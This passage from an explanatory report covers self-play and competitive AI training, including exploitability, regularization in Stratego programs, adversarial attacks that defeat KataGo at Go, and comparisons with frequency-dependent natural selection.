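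With these changes, the smaller model reached 52.6 after five rounds and was still improving. Removing the penalty for resembling earlier questions reduced the score to 49.9, and going back to comparing wording reduced it to 50.5. However, GPT-4o still classed 53 percent of the new questions as repeats at the end.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the solver was improving or the questions were just changing. They took 200 questions from each round and used GPT-4o's answers as a fixed standard. In every round, the solver scored between 47 and 51 percent on the new questions written for it. On the first round's questions, its score rose from 47.5 percent before training to 60.5 percent at the end. The fifth round's questions were harder, and the original model answered only 39 percent of them correctly. The solver had improved, but its score on new questions stayed about the same because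 the challenger was writing harder ones.

A falling score can be just as misleading. In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), which also builds on R-Zero, the solver's accuracy dropped sharply each time the challenger supplied new questions, because the new questions were harder.

### Proposers that write whole environments

Some recent proposers write entire environments, including the rules, the rewards and the test for success. In *SPADE* (2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues, several of whom also worked on SPIRAL, trained one model both to design such environments as Python programs and to act in them. The designer writes a new verifier for each environment, but Python itself stays fixed, as do the checks that each environment must pass before it is used in training.

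The designer also writes a hint for each environment. Part of the designer's reward is the solver's average score with the hint minus its average score without it. This difference is zero if the environment is so easy that the solver succeeds without the hint, or if it is impossible even with the hint. The rest of the reward favours environments in which the solver wins between 40 and 60 percent of the time.

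Training with SPADE raised a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's average score on eight benchmarks from 50.2 to 58.3. Training on either a large set of hand-built environments or a fixed set written by GPT-5.5, a stronger model, raised it to 53.0. This supports the idea that tasks should change with the solver, but the GPT-5.5 version also lacked SPADE's memory of earlier environments, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of changing the tasks.

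The designer needed outside material to avoid repeating itself. SPADE gives it passages from 15,000 mathematics and science documents as starting points. Without them, it wrote the same rotating-maze task 41 times in a row, and the average score reached only 53.5. When the researchers kept the documents but removed both the designer's training and its memory, practice on the self-written tasks lowered the solver's score to 40.5, well below where it started.

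*COvolve* (2026), by Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues, addresses forgetting. It uses GPT-5.2 to write both environments, such as mazes with locked doors, and policies for acting in them. As in Core War, only the programs evolve. The method adapts policy-space response oracles by treating the environments as the opposing player's strategies. In each round, GPT-5.2 writes several new environments, and the method adds to its collection the one in which the equilibrium mixture of policies does worst.

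A mixture of policies can have a better worst result than any of the policies alone. Suppose an old policy succeeds every time in the first maze but only 20 percent of the time in the second, while a newer policy succeeds 40 percent of the time in the first and 80 percent in the second. The newer policy alone has a worst result of 40 percent. Using the old policy for a third of the attempts and the newer one for the rest gives 60 percent in both mazes.

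In the experiments, the latest policy often did worse in earlier environments, while the mixture maintained its performance across the whole collection. In an unfamiliar town in a driving simulator, the mixture succeeded 71 percent of the time and the latest policy 62 percent, averaged over only two runs. Both succeeded every time on three unfamiliar mazes.

The environment designer gains when the policies fail, so it could win by writing impossible mazes. Sygkounas and colleagues prevent this by restricting it to building blocks that guarantee a solvable maze. Absolute Zero and PopuLoRA avoid the same problem by giving no reward for tasks that no attempt solves.

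### Use in leading models

None of these experiments shows what, if anything, such training contributes to the leading commercial models. The experiments mostly trained open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, and the papers include no figures from the leading laboratories on their use of opponents or task-setters that learn. Liu and colleagues cite news reports that major laboratories have considered spending more than $1 billion a year on training environments. But they describe these environments as fixed collections that don't adapt to the learner, so the reports are not evidence of self-play.

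## Whether competitive training has a fixed target after all

In proposer-solver training, the verifier stays the same while the tasks change. The rules of Go and the payoffs of rock-paper-scissors also stay the same throughout training. For two-player zero-sum games, the minimax theorem of 1928 implies that the payoffs determine a fixed standard of good play. One could therefore object that self-play has a fixed target, and that the changing opponents are only a means of reaching it.

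### The minimax theorem

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player has to announce its strategy before the opponent chooses. It loses every time if it announces a single move, but not if it announces that it will pick each move with probability one third, because the opponent gains nothing from knowing the probabilities.

John von Neumann proved that this holds generally. Let u(x, y) be the first player's average payoff when it plays mixture x against mixture y. In every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies,

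max over x of (min over y of u(x, y)) = min over y of (max over x of u(x, y))

On the left, the first player announces its mixture and the opponent gives the most damaging reply, while on the right the opponent announces first. The two sides are equal, so announcing first is no disadvantage if the player chooses the right mixture. Game theorists call this common number the value of the game.

In a symmetric game the value is zero, since neither role has an advantage. Some strategy therefore at least breaks even on average against every opponent, even one that has studied it. These are the Nash equilibrium strategies, and they don't depend on who else is playing. If the game has few enough strategies to list, a computer can find an equilibrium fairly quickly by linear programming.

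### Exploitability as a fixed score

Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of this standard. In a symmetric zero-sum game, the exploitability of x is the most that any opponent can win against it:

e(x) = max over y of u(y, x)

Against a player that chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s, rock earns s − p on average, paper earns r − s and scissors earns p − r. The player's exploitability is the largest of these three values.

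| Strategy (r, p, s) | Rock earns | Paper earns | Scissors earns | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | −0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Zhang and colleagues use a formula that also covers games in which the players have different roles. It calculates how much each player could gain by switching to a best response while the others keep their strategies, then averages these gains. The result is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. For two copies of one strategy in rock-paper-scissors, the formula gives the figures in the table.

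So every strategy has a score, its exploitability, that is independent of the population, as every policy has in a maze. In rock-paper-scissors, the best score belongs to playing each move a third of the time. Moving in a straight line from any other strategy towards that one lowers exploitability steadily, halving it by the midpoint.

A strategy with a low score doesn't necessarily win often, though. Playing rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each only breaks even on average against a player who always chooses rock, while paper beats that player every time. The best strategy for winning a tournament full of rock players is therefore a different target from the safest strategy against everyone.

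### What each update improves

Even if a fixed score exists, training may not improve it. Calculating exploitability requires the best response to the current agent, and for a neural network, finding even an approximate one takes a separate training run. Self-play skips this step and instead trains the agent to get better results against a copy of itself.

In rock-paper-scissors, a single update can make a policy better against its previous version but more exploitable overall. Suppose a policy plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Paper does well against a copy of this policy, so training shifts the probabilities to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The new policy beats the old one by 0.12 points per game, but scissors now wins 0.4 points per game against it, so exploitability has risen from 0.3 to 0.4. A shift half as large would have lowered exploitability to 0.15.

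In the disc game, exploitability is proportional to the agent's distance from the centre, so the fastest way to reduce it is to move straight inward. Self-play always moves the agent at a right angle to that direction. With steps of 0.1, the agent beats its predecessor every time, but its exploitability rises by 17 percent over 32 updates.

In a transitive game, by contrast, the objection is correct. An agent's exploitability is the highest attainable rating minus its own rating, so any update that raises its rating lowers its exploitability by the same amount.

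The fixed standard also reappears in fictitious play, where the average of past play converges to equilibrium. Lechon-Alonso and colleagues point out that someone running a simulation can calculate this average afterwards, but that an average over a long history doesn't describe a population at any particular time. Similarly, it doesn't describe the latest checkpoint, which is a problem for a developer who releases only that checkpoint.

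### Games that reduce to one function

A potential game has a single function P, called the potential, such that whenever one player changes its strategy and the others don't, the change in that player's payoff equals the change in P. Players that improve their own payoffs one at a time therefore always raise P.

The hawk-dove game is an example. Let P be 1 if the two animals play differently and 0 if they play alike. If two doves meet and one switches to hawk, its payoff rises from 1 to 2. If two hawks meet and one switches to dove, its payoff rises from −1 to 0. In both cases, P also rises by 1. If a share p of the population are hawks, the average of P over random pairs is 2p(1 − p), which is highest when p is one half. Selection moves the population to that share.

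Selection in this game therefore does maximize a fixed function, P. But no animal receives P as a payoff, and if the population starts with mostly doves, the average payoff falls while P rises. Someone who knew only that evolution was maximizing something here might well guess the wrong quantity.

Rock-paper-scissors has no potential, as four moves are enough to show. Both players start with rock.

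1. The first player switches to paper and gains 1.
2. The second switches to scissors and gains 2.
3. The first switches back to rock and gains 2.
4. The second switches back to rock and gains 1.

Each change improved the payoff of the player who made it, and both players are back where they began. No function can rise at every step of this cycle, because it would need two different values at the same starting point.

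A symmetric zero-sum game is a potential game exactly when it is transitive. If the result of v playing w is f(v) − f(w), where f is a player's rating, the potential is f(v) + f(w), since each player gains by raising its own rating. Lechon-Alonso and colleagues note that most games combine a potential part with a harmonic part, which produces circling. A game reduces exactly to optimization only if its harmonic part is zero.

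### More players and shared interests

The minimax theorem covers two players with opposed interests, so it doesn't apply to hawk-dove, which isn't zero-sum. In hawk-dove's two lopsided equilibria, the hawk earns 2 and the dove 0, so unlike in a zero-sum game, a player's expected payoff depends on which equilibrium is reached. If each animal plays hawk because it expects the equilibrium that favours it, both earn −1. The even mixture isn't safe either, since it loses on average to a pure hawk.

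None of this can happen in a two-player zero-sum game, because all equilibria have the same value and a player can take its strategy from any of them without knowing which one the opponent has chosen.

These guarantees can fail with three players, even if the payoffs still sum to zero. For example, hawk-dove becomes zero-sum if we add a bystander who makes no choices and whose payoff is minus the sum of the other two players' payoffs. This doesn't change the original players' choices or payoffs, so they have the same difficulties as before.

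Averaging also becomes less useful. Many learning rules still guarantee that average play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. This amounts to a Nash equilibrium in a two-player zero-sum game, but Lechon-Alonso and colleagues warn that in other games it can consist entirely of strategies that are worse than some alternative no matter what the opponent does.

Exploitability is still defined in all these games and is still zero at equilibrium, but zero exploitability no longer means that a strategy is safe. The proposer-solver systems play games that are not zero-sum, so a fixed standard for them has to come from elsewhere, such as the verifier.

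In 2003, Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved that no uncoupled learning rule reaches a Nash equilibrium in every game from every starting point. A rule is uncoupled if each player adjusts its strategy using its own payoffs and the others' behaviour, without knowing the others' payoffs. The replicator equation, fictitious play and ordinary reinforcement learning are all uncoupled.

The theorem applies to deterministic rules that respond smoothly to current play. Rules that experiment at random and remember the past can still reach an equilibrium, though the search may be impractically long. The theorem also doesn't rule out reaching one in two-player zero-sum games, where a player that knows its own payoffs also knows its opponent's.

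### Turning a circle into an inward spiral

Regularization here means penalizing a policy for moving away from a reference policy. It can make the latest strategy converge, so no averaging is needed.

In a disc game with the reference at the centre, for example, a penalty reduces the agent's result by α/2 times its squared distance from the reference. Each update then combines the usual sideways push with an inward pull of strength α. With α = 0.1 and steps of 0.1, each update multiplies the squared distance from the centre by (1 − 0.01)² + 0.1² = 0.9901. Over 32 updates, exploitability falls by 15 percent, whereas it rose by 17 percent without the penalty.

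The steps must be small relative to the penalty. With a step size of 0.3 and α still at 0.1, each update multiplies the squared distance by (1 − 0.03)² + 0.3² = 1.03, and the agent spirals outward again. For weak penalties, the step size can be at most about 2α.

This example cheats by placing the reference at the equilibrium, which a developer doesn't know in advance. If the reference is at (1, 0) instead, the agent settles at a compromise about a tenth as far from the centre. There are two ways to get closer:

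- Make the compromise the new reference and train again. In the disc game, each round reduces the remaining distance to about a tenth.
- Weaken the penalty gradually. With α = 0.01, the compromise is only a hundredth as far from the centre as the reference, but the steps then have to be smaller than about 0.02.

DeepMind's program DeepNash used the first method in 2022 to learn Stratego, a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10³³ possible ways. Players have to bluff, and bluffing is frequency-dependent. One of the researchers explains in Zewe's *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego* (2026) that a bluff loses value the more often a player uses it.

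### Stratego

*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer program, Ataraxos, trained entirely through self-play. One network arranges the pieces and gets a bonus for variety. Another moves them and is penalized for departing from random legal moves. The regularization, including this penalty, is strong at first and weakens during training, and the updates also get smaller.

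The researchers say that keeping the size of the updates in proportion to the regularization damps the cycles and chaos that hidden information would otherwise cause. When they weakened the regularization too quickly, the program improved fast at first, but then its play lost variety, which left it less able to learn and often easy to exploit.

Before each move, Ataraxos also simulates possible continuations, with its own network playing both sides. It then adjusts its policy for that one decision, with a penalty for straying from what the network learned in training. This search raised its Elo rating from 2,095 to 2,218, but without the penalty, search lowered it to 1,733. Sokota and colleagues explain that the search was then finding moves that exploited quirks of its own network and failed against other opponents.

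Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, who earned a bonus for every win or draw. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, so he could look for a weakness and use it repeatedly. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew four and lost one. At the 2025 world championship, it won 38 of 40 games against attendees.

DeepNash had a weaker record. It won 42 of 50 online games in 2022, but Sokota and colleagues note that its opponents were far from the top level and didn't know they were playing a program. At the 2023 world championship it won 19 games and lost 9, and it lost most of its games against the highest-ranked players it met. They estimate that DeepNash cost at least $3 million to train and Ataraxos less than $8,000.

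These results don't show how much of the improvement came from regularization, since Ataraxos also differed from DeepNash in its networks, search and choice of training data. They also don't measure exploitability, which nobody can calculate exactly for a game this large. Twenty games against a champion who was looking for weaknesses are better evidence than most programs have, but a trained adversary can play millions of games and might find weaknesses the champion missed.

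Plain self-play may be enough for a program to beat the best people at some games. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) used it to train an agent for a strategy game with hidden information, with rewards only for winning and losing. The agent beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. A running average of the network's parameters consistently played better than the latest version. This resembles fictitious play, although averaging parameters is not the same as mixing past strategies.

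### Beating a superhuman Go program

Like any board game without hidden information or chance, Go must have an unbeatable strategy. KataGo, a Go program trained through self-play, is far stronger than any human, so one might expect it to play close to that strategy.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested this by training an adversary, a program whose only purpose was to beat KataGo. It worked much like one of AlphaStar's main exploiters, but its target stayed frozen and it had far more time:

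1. The adversary started from a random network and played against frozen versions of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo and not to imitate it.
2. When looking ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could query the network but not see the numbers inside.
3. It began with early checkpoints of KataGo. Whenever it won often enough, it moved on to a later checkpoint or let KataGo search more deeply.

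Training the first adversary took 0.13 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers blocked this attack with a hand-written rule and trained a second adversary.

This one lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically rated its chance of winning above 99 percent for most of the game and often noticed the danger only one move before the capture. The amount of search, in positions examined per move, made surprisingly little difference:

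| KataGo's search per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 positions | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million positions | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million positions | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo already plays much better than the best humans when it examines 4,096 positions. At that level, the adversary's average result against KataGo is 0.946, counting a win as +1 and a loss as −1. A perfect best response would do at least as well, so KataGo's exploitability is at least 0.946, close to the value of 1 for a player who always chooses rock in rock-paper-scissors.

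The adversary beats KataGo but loses even to amateurs, whom KataGo beats, so the three form a strategy cycle in real play. Czarnecki and colleagues' hypothesis that cycles disappear near the highest levels of Go may still be true, but if it is, KataGo has not reached the level where they disappear.

A human could exploit the same weakness, and other programs had it too. A Go expert among the researchers learned the method from the adversary's games and won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. The expert won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Without further training, the adversary also won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs.

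Finding the weakness took the adversary a lot of computation, about 14 percent of what KataGo used in training, but KataGo had not found it with far more self-play. A likely reason is that neither copy of KataGo ever tried to set this trap, so training never corrected the mistake. This failure differs from the circling in the disc game because KataGo kept getting stronger overall, though only in the kinds of positions that its own play produced.

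### Three attempts at a defence

After Wang and colleagues published an early version of their results, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 percent of its training games from positions with such rings. The original adversary soon lost nearly every game, but after further training it won 47 percent of games against a May 2023 version of KataGo that examined 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. One was an arms race of nine rounds, in which KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary and the adversary then learned to beat the new KataGo. The other replaced KataGo's type of network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly. New adversaries beat all three:

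| Defended program | Attack | Program's search per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, final adversary | Ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, separate adversary | Ring | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

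In the two-stone gift, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then prevents KataGo from recapturing.

The arms race is the most informative case because it did not cycle. Given a modest amount of search, each new version of KataGo generally beat all the earlier adversaries, and new adversaries generally beat the earlier versions of KataGo. In Nolfi and Pagliuca's terms, this was historical progress but not global progress, because an adversary that had never played the intermediate versions still found a ring attack that worked. People see little difference between these attacks and can defend against all of them about equally well, but KataGo apparently learned to defend against each one separately.

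The defences did make attacks harder. The separate adversary won only 4 percent of its games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the research organization FAR.AI, reports that the 65 percent win rate in the table fell to 27 percent when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. Tseng and colleagues therefore also judge a program by how much computation an attacker needs to beat it. The final adversary of the arms race had used 26 percent as much computation as the program it attacked, and the separate adversary had used less than 5 percent as much.

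The vision transformer's failure makes the type of network a less likely cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play but can't rule out a more general weakness of deep learning. They suggest training against many more kinds of attack, or using policy-space response oracles or DeepNash's method. They tested none of these. A method that stops cycling would not necessarily get a program to visit positions it otherwise never reaches.

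These tests don't cover the stronger networks that the KataGo project released in March and April 2026. In ordinary play, the program remains well ahead of people. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it two games to one in July 2026 (강, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, 2026). But Shin had a two-stone head start (羊城晚报, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*, 2026), and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move.

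In an August 2026 livestream covered by 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), the former world champion Ke Jie said that people can now beat the strongest Go programs by deliberately playing absurd, messy moves, even after giving them a nine-stone head start. This closely matches the ring attack, including the size of the head start, so Ke may have been describing that older discovery rather than a test of the newest networks.

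## How far the comparison with natural selection holds

Rock-paper-scissors can send both evolving populations and self-play agents round in circles, which suggests that the two processes share more than a loose resemblance. Their parts correspond as follows:

| Natural selection | Competitive training | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Policy | A population can contain many types at once, but plain self-play has one policy |
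| Fitness | Win rate against current opponents | Fitness directly changes how common a type is; a win rate affects the opponents only through the developer's rules |
| Population | Opponent pool | A pool can include policies that training has already replaced |
| Mutation, then selection | Gradient step | Mutations are random; a gradient step follows an estimate of what will raise the reward |

A gradient step slightly changes all the numbers in a network, in the direction that raises the expected reward fastest. For symmetric zero-sum games, the same equation describes both self-play training and frequency-dependent selection.

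### A population of one type

The biological theory closest to self-play is adaptive dynamics. Metz (2012), in *Adaptive dynamics*, lists its main simplifying assumptions: reproduction is clonal, mutations are rare, and each mutation has a small effect. Clonal offspring are exact copies of their parent unless they carry a mutation. At any time, nearly the whole population therefore belongs to one type, called the resident, and evolution goes as follows:

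1. A mutant appears that differs slightly from the resident. It is so rare that it meets almost nobody but residents.
2. If it does worse against residents than they do against one another, it dies out.
3. If it does better, it can spread and usually replaces them.
4. Its type is now the resident, and the next mutant has to compete against that.

The frozen copy in self-play has the same role as the resident. Lechon-Alonso and colleagues accordingly class self-play as a form of adaptive dynamics with a population of one type. Apart from a factor for speed, both follow the equation

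dx/dt = C v(x)

Here x is the list of traits or network parameters, and v(x) is the direction in which a small change would most improve the result against a copy of x. The matrix C describes how much variation is available in each direction. Plain self-play does not need C, because the agent moves directly along v(x).

In evolution, C depends on the mutations. Suppose an animal would gain equally from being a little larger or a little faster, but mutations produce four times as much variance in size as in speed. Size then evolves four times as fast. If mutations never affect speed, speed stays the same however useful a change would be. In the disc game, uneven variation does not stop the cycling. A fourfold imbalance turns the agent's circle into an ellipse twice as long as it is wide.

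Biologists call the evolutionary version the canonical equation. Metz and de Kovel explain that its derivation assumes population changes and mutations happen on separate timescales, so that a population settles down before the next mutant arrives.

Evolution follows v(x) only on average. About half of all very small mutations are harmful, and selection has to remove them. A gradient step skips this trial and error, which is a large advantage for large networks. Suppose someone made a random change to the 159 million parameters of OpenAI Five and kept it only if it helped. The typical improvement would be less than a ten-thousandth of that from a step of the same size along the exact gradient. Reinforcement learning has to estimate the gradient from games, so its advantage is smaller than this.

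In another respect, adaptive dynamics describes networks better than it describes most animals. A program can copy a network exactly, but sexual reproduction mixes genes from two parents. Gyllenberg, Metz and Service (2011) point out in *When do optimisation arguments make evolutionary sense?* that a successful mutant does not always replace the resident in a sexual species. Animals with one copy of the new gene may do better than those with two, in which case both versions of the gene persist.

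The same chapter contains a close parallel to the uninformative win rate in self-play. An established population neither dies out nor grows without limit, so its long-run growth rate must be zero. A type that later displaces it also has a growth rate of zero once established, even if it took over easily. Biologists therefore can't measure progress by the growth rate of the established type, just as developers can't measure it by an agent's results against itself.

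### The equivalence for mixed populations

The replicator equation seems to describe a different process, since it tracks the shares of many types, none of which ever changes. Lechon-Alonso and colleagues nevertheless prove that in symmetric zero-sum games it is equivalent to adaptive dynamics. The proof describes each type by its disc-game coordinates, y, and follows their average over the population, ȳ:

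dȳ/dt = Cov(y) v(ȳ)

v(ȳ) is the direction in which a self-play agent at ȳ would move. The covariance matrix, Cov(y), takes the place of C and measures how widely the types in the population are spread in each direction. The average thus moves like a self-play agent whose steps depend on how varied the population is.

We can check this in rock-paper-scissors by placing rock at the top of a circle, paper at the lower right and scissors at the lower left, a third of a turn apart. If half the population plays rock and a quarter plays each of the others, the population's average position is a quarter of the way from the centre to rock. A self-play agent there would move clockwise, which means straight to the right. According to the replicator equation, rock's share stays the same for the moment, while paper's grows at a rate of 0.0625 and scissors' shrinks at the same rate. Paper and scissors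 are at the same height, so the population's average position also moves straight to the right.

The speeds can differ greatly, though. If 98 percent of the population plays rock and 1 percent plays each of the others, the average is almost four times as far from the centre as before, so a self-play agent at that point would move almost four times as fast. But paper's share grows at a rate of only 0.0097, less than a sixth of the earlier figure, because there are so few paper players to reproduce. Selection can act only on variation that already exists, whereas a gradient step can change a policy that has no competing variants.

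The equivalence is exact for any starting mixture if a finite number of disc games describes the contest. Otherwise it holds for approximations that can be made as close to the real game as desired. The average and the starting population together determine the share of every type, although calculating the shares this way is usually impractical.

A network's parameters are not disc-game coordinates, but by the chain rule, a gradient step on the parameters moves the agent's coordinates according to the same equation. Here C depends on how strongly the parameters affect each coordinate. So in these games, an evolving population and a network in self-play both follow v, as far as the available variation or the network's structure allows. The theorem does not cover games that aren't zero-sum, such as hawk-dove or the contest between a proposer and a solver.

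### When evolution maximizes something

Biologists often predict traits by assuming that evolution maximizes some quantity, such as the energy an animal gains per hour. *When does evolution optimize?* (Metz, Mylius and Diekmann, 2008) works out exactly when such a quantity exists. It expresses fitness as ρ(X, E), where X is the type and E is its environment, meaning everything outside the individual that affects its survival and reproduction. E includes the rest of the population, so the types already present help determine it.

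Their condition amounts to the following. Each type must have a fixed score, s(X), and each environment a threshold, h(E), such that

ρ(X, E) has the same sign as s(X) − h(E)

A type then grows if its score is above the threshold and declines if it is below. Residents have a growth rate of zero, so the threshold in the environment they create equals their own score. A mutant can invade only if its score is higher, so each replacement raises the residents' score, s.

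Competition for a single nutrient is an example. Suppose plants of types A, B and C can maintain their numbers only if the soil contains at least 5, 3 and 2 units of the nutrient respectively. Type A grows until it has reduced the nutrient to 5 units. Type B can still grow at that level and reduces it to 3, so A dies out. Type C then reduces it to 2, and B dies out. The plants improved steadily in one respect, because evolution minimized the amount of nutrient they need. But the soil became poorer at every step, and no resident ended up with a higher growth rate than the one before. Any rising score has this downside, because residents with higher scores create environments in which a type needs a higher score to survive.

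In the hawk-dove game, no scores can meet the condition. A rare hawk spreads among doves, so hawk would need the higher score, but a rare dove also spreads among hawks, so dove would need it too. The game's potential, 2p(1 − p), is a property of the whole population and can't be used to rank hawk against dove.

Gyllenberg and colleagues show that a single rock-paper-scissors cycle also rules out a fixed score. In a symmetric zero-sum game, if one type can invade another, the second can't invade the first, so the problem with hawks and doves can't arise. Under mild technical conditions, such a game therefore has a fixed score if and only if it has no cycles, counting cycles in which some pairs draw.

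Every monotonic game meets this condition, with the rating f as the score. But some games that meet it are not monotonic, as in Bertrand and colleagues' example of three players. The players form no cycle, so the scores 3, 2 and 1 correctly predict who replaces whom. Yet the second player wins 95 percent of its games against the third, while the first wins only 55 percent of its games against the third, which is impossible in a monotonic game.

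Metz and colleagues also give a stricter condition for evolution to simply maximize the growth rate, r. Growth rates must rank the types in the same order in every environment. In a game, this means that results against any one opponent rank all agents correctly.

| Game | Results against any one opponent rank all agents correctly | Some fixed score predicts who replaces whom |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonic games | Yes | Yes |
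| Bertrand and colleagues' three players | No | Yes |
| Rock-paper-scissors | No | No |

The middle row shows that a fixed score may be a poor guide to the course of training. An agent training against the third player would earn more by becoming like the second player than by becoming like the first, although no player beats the first. Likewise, in a population mostly of third players, the second type initially spreads faster than the first and loses to it only later.

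Gyllenberg and colleagues argue that a genuine optimization principle must predict the outcome whichever types are available. Otherwise, one could always find where evolution ends up and then choose any function with its maximum there, which would explain nothing. Exploitability fails this test in rock-paper-scissors. Rock and paper each have an exploitability of 1, so the measure ranks them equally, but paper would take over if scissors were unavailable.

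According to Gyllenberg and colleagues, optimization models have worked so well in biology because an evolutionarily stable type maximizes fitness in the environment it creates. A biologist who measures that environment can treat it as fixed and often predict the animal's traits correctly. The method fails when the environment itself will change, as it might under new fishing rules. Similarly, a finished agent may be a best response to its final opponents, but this doesn't tell us what it would have become if trained against different ones.

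Metz and colleagues conclude that pure optimization is valid only when the feedback between a population and its environment is particularly simple. Rohr and Loeuille (2022) go further, citing several studies as evidence that evolution rarely optimizes biological systems, including whole ecosystems.

### How frequency dependence can help

Frequency dependence can also help a population reach a fixed target. Kaznatcheev (2020), in *Evolution is exponentially more powerful with frequency-dependent selection*, starts from computer scientist Leslie Valiant's model of evolution as a kind of learning. In this model, an organism's fitness depends on how well it responds, on average, to challenges drawn from a fixed distribution. Populations can adapt to some environments in a reasonable time, but not to others.

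The standard example of an environment that is too hard is Parity. Each challenge is a string of zeros and ones, and the correct response depends on whether a hidden set of positions contains an even or odd number of ones. If all strings are equally likely, an organism that uses the wrong set responds correctly half the time, even if its set is wrong by only one position. Its average success therefore does not show how close its set is to the correct one. With 50 positions there are about 10¹⁵ possible sets.

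Kaznatcheev lets the population influence which challenges its members face, so that a mutant's fitness depends on how common it is. The paper proves that evolution can then solve Parity in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows only as some fixed power of the number of positions. The process has two stages:

1. Single mutations quickly take the population to one of exponentially many local peaks, where no single mutation would help.
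2. A double mutation followed by a single mutation takes it from one local peak to another, and repeating this brings it to the one global peak.

The steps between peaks depend on competition between residents and mutants in a finite population, so the replicator equation, which assumes an infinite population, would not capture them. Short bursts of frequency-dependent selection are enough for these steps, so the challenges need not keep shifting.

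Training has a counterpart to this result, since opponents or tasks that change with the learner can produce skills that a fixed set does not. But the proof concerns one environment, specially constructed with a suitable kind of interaction. It shows that frequency dependence can make evolution far more powerful, but not how often it does. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, frequency dependence produces no lasting progress. The theorem also shows that a changing objective can coexist with a fixed target. Parity has a single best solution throughout, and the population reaches it because selection doesn't always follow the fixed fitness landscape.

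### What developers control

Developers of competitive training can choose several things that nobody chooses in nature, including the payoffs. In nature, payoffs depend on factors such as climate, food and predators, and change with them. OpenAI's researchers, by contrast, made their Dota 2 rewards zero-sum by subtracting the other team's average reward. Developers can thus decide whether a two-player game has the properties that the minimax theorem and the equivalence proof require. A fight that injures both animals lacks these properties, and selection can't change its rules.

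Developers also choose which agents play each other. In the replicator equation, a type that makes up 1 percent of the population accounts for 1 percent of encounters. In AlphaStar's league, a single checkpoint out of 100 could account for nearly half of an agent's games if it was the only one that usually beat that agent. A rare but effective counter-strategy therefore puts strong pressure on a learner immediately, whereas in a well-mixed natural population it has little effect until it spreads.

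When selection eliminates a type, the survivors no longer face it and can lose their defences against it. In training, developers can bring old policies back from checkpoints at any time, but this doesn't guarantee that the cycling stops. Lechon-Alonso and colleagues solved the disc game for an agent that improves in small steps against the average of all its past versions. The agent circles ever more slowly but also spirals outwards, and each lap eventually multiplies its distance from the centre by several hundred. A bounded disc would stop it at the edge. This result doesn't contradict Robinson's theorem about fictitious play, which concerns the average strategy of players that jump to an exact best response each time.

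Finally, developers can stop training, test many checkpoints, and release the best one or a mixture of them, even if the latest is bad. A natural population has no final version, and biologists who sample it find it at whatever point it has reached in its cycle.

### Parasites from old mud

Something like a checkpoint sometimes survives in nature. The water flea *Daphnia magna* lays eggs that can lie dormant in mud for decades. Spores of *Pasteuria ramosa*, a bacterium that infects and sterilizes the fleas, survive in the same mud. In 2007, Ellen Decaestecker and colleagues published an experiment that used these eggs and spores to replay part of the arms race between the two species.

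Researchers took sediment from a Belgian pond and divided it into layers, each covering a few years. They hatched water flea eggs from each layer and exposed the fleas to parasites from the same layer, the older layer below and the more recent layer above. This resembles playing a checkpoint against opponents from the same, earlier and later points in training.

Parasites from the same layer as the fleas infected more of them on average than parasites from the past or the future. If parasites had kept getting better at infecting fleas in general, those from the future would have infected the most. The parasites had adapted to the fleas of their own time, and later parasites had lost some of their advantage against those fleas as they adapted to newer hosts. Nolfi and Pagliuca would call this local progress without lasting historical progress. Decaestecker and colleagues found that a model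 with negative frequency-dependent selection produced the same pattern.

During the arms race, the ability to infect fleas fluctuated with no steady trend, but the harm infection caused increased over time. A league can likewise contain cycles among some strategies while its agents get stronger overall.

The experiment was much coarser than a test between checkpoints. Each layer mixed fleas and parasites from several years, and the comparisons covered only neighbouring layers, so the results don't show a complete cycle. Developers can play every checkpoint against every other thousands of times. They also know the checkpoints' order and can rerun training from any of them.

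### What evolution implies about the goals of AI

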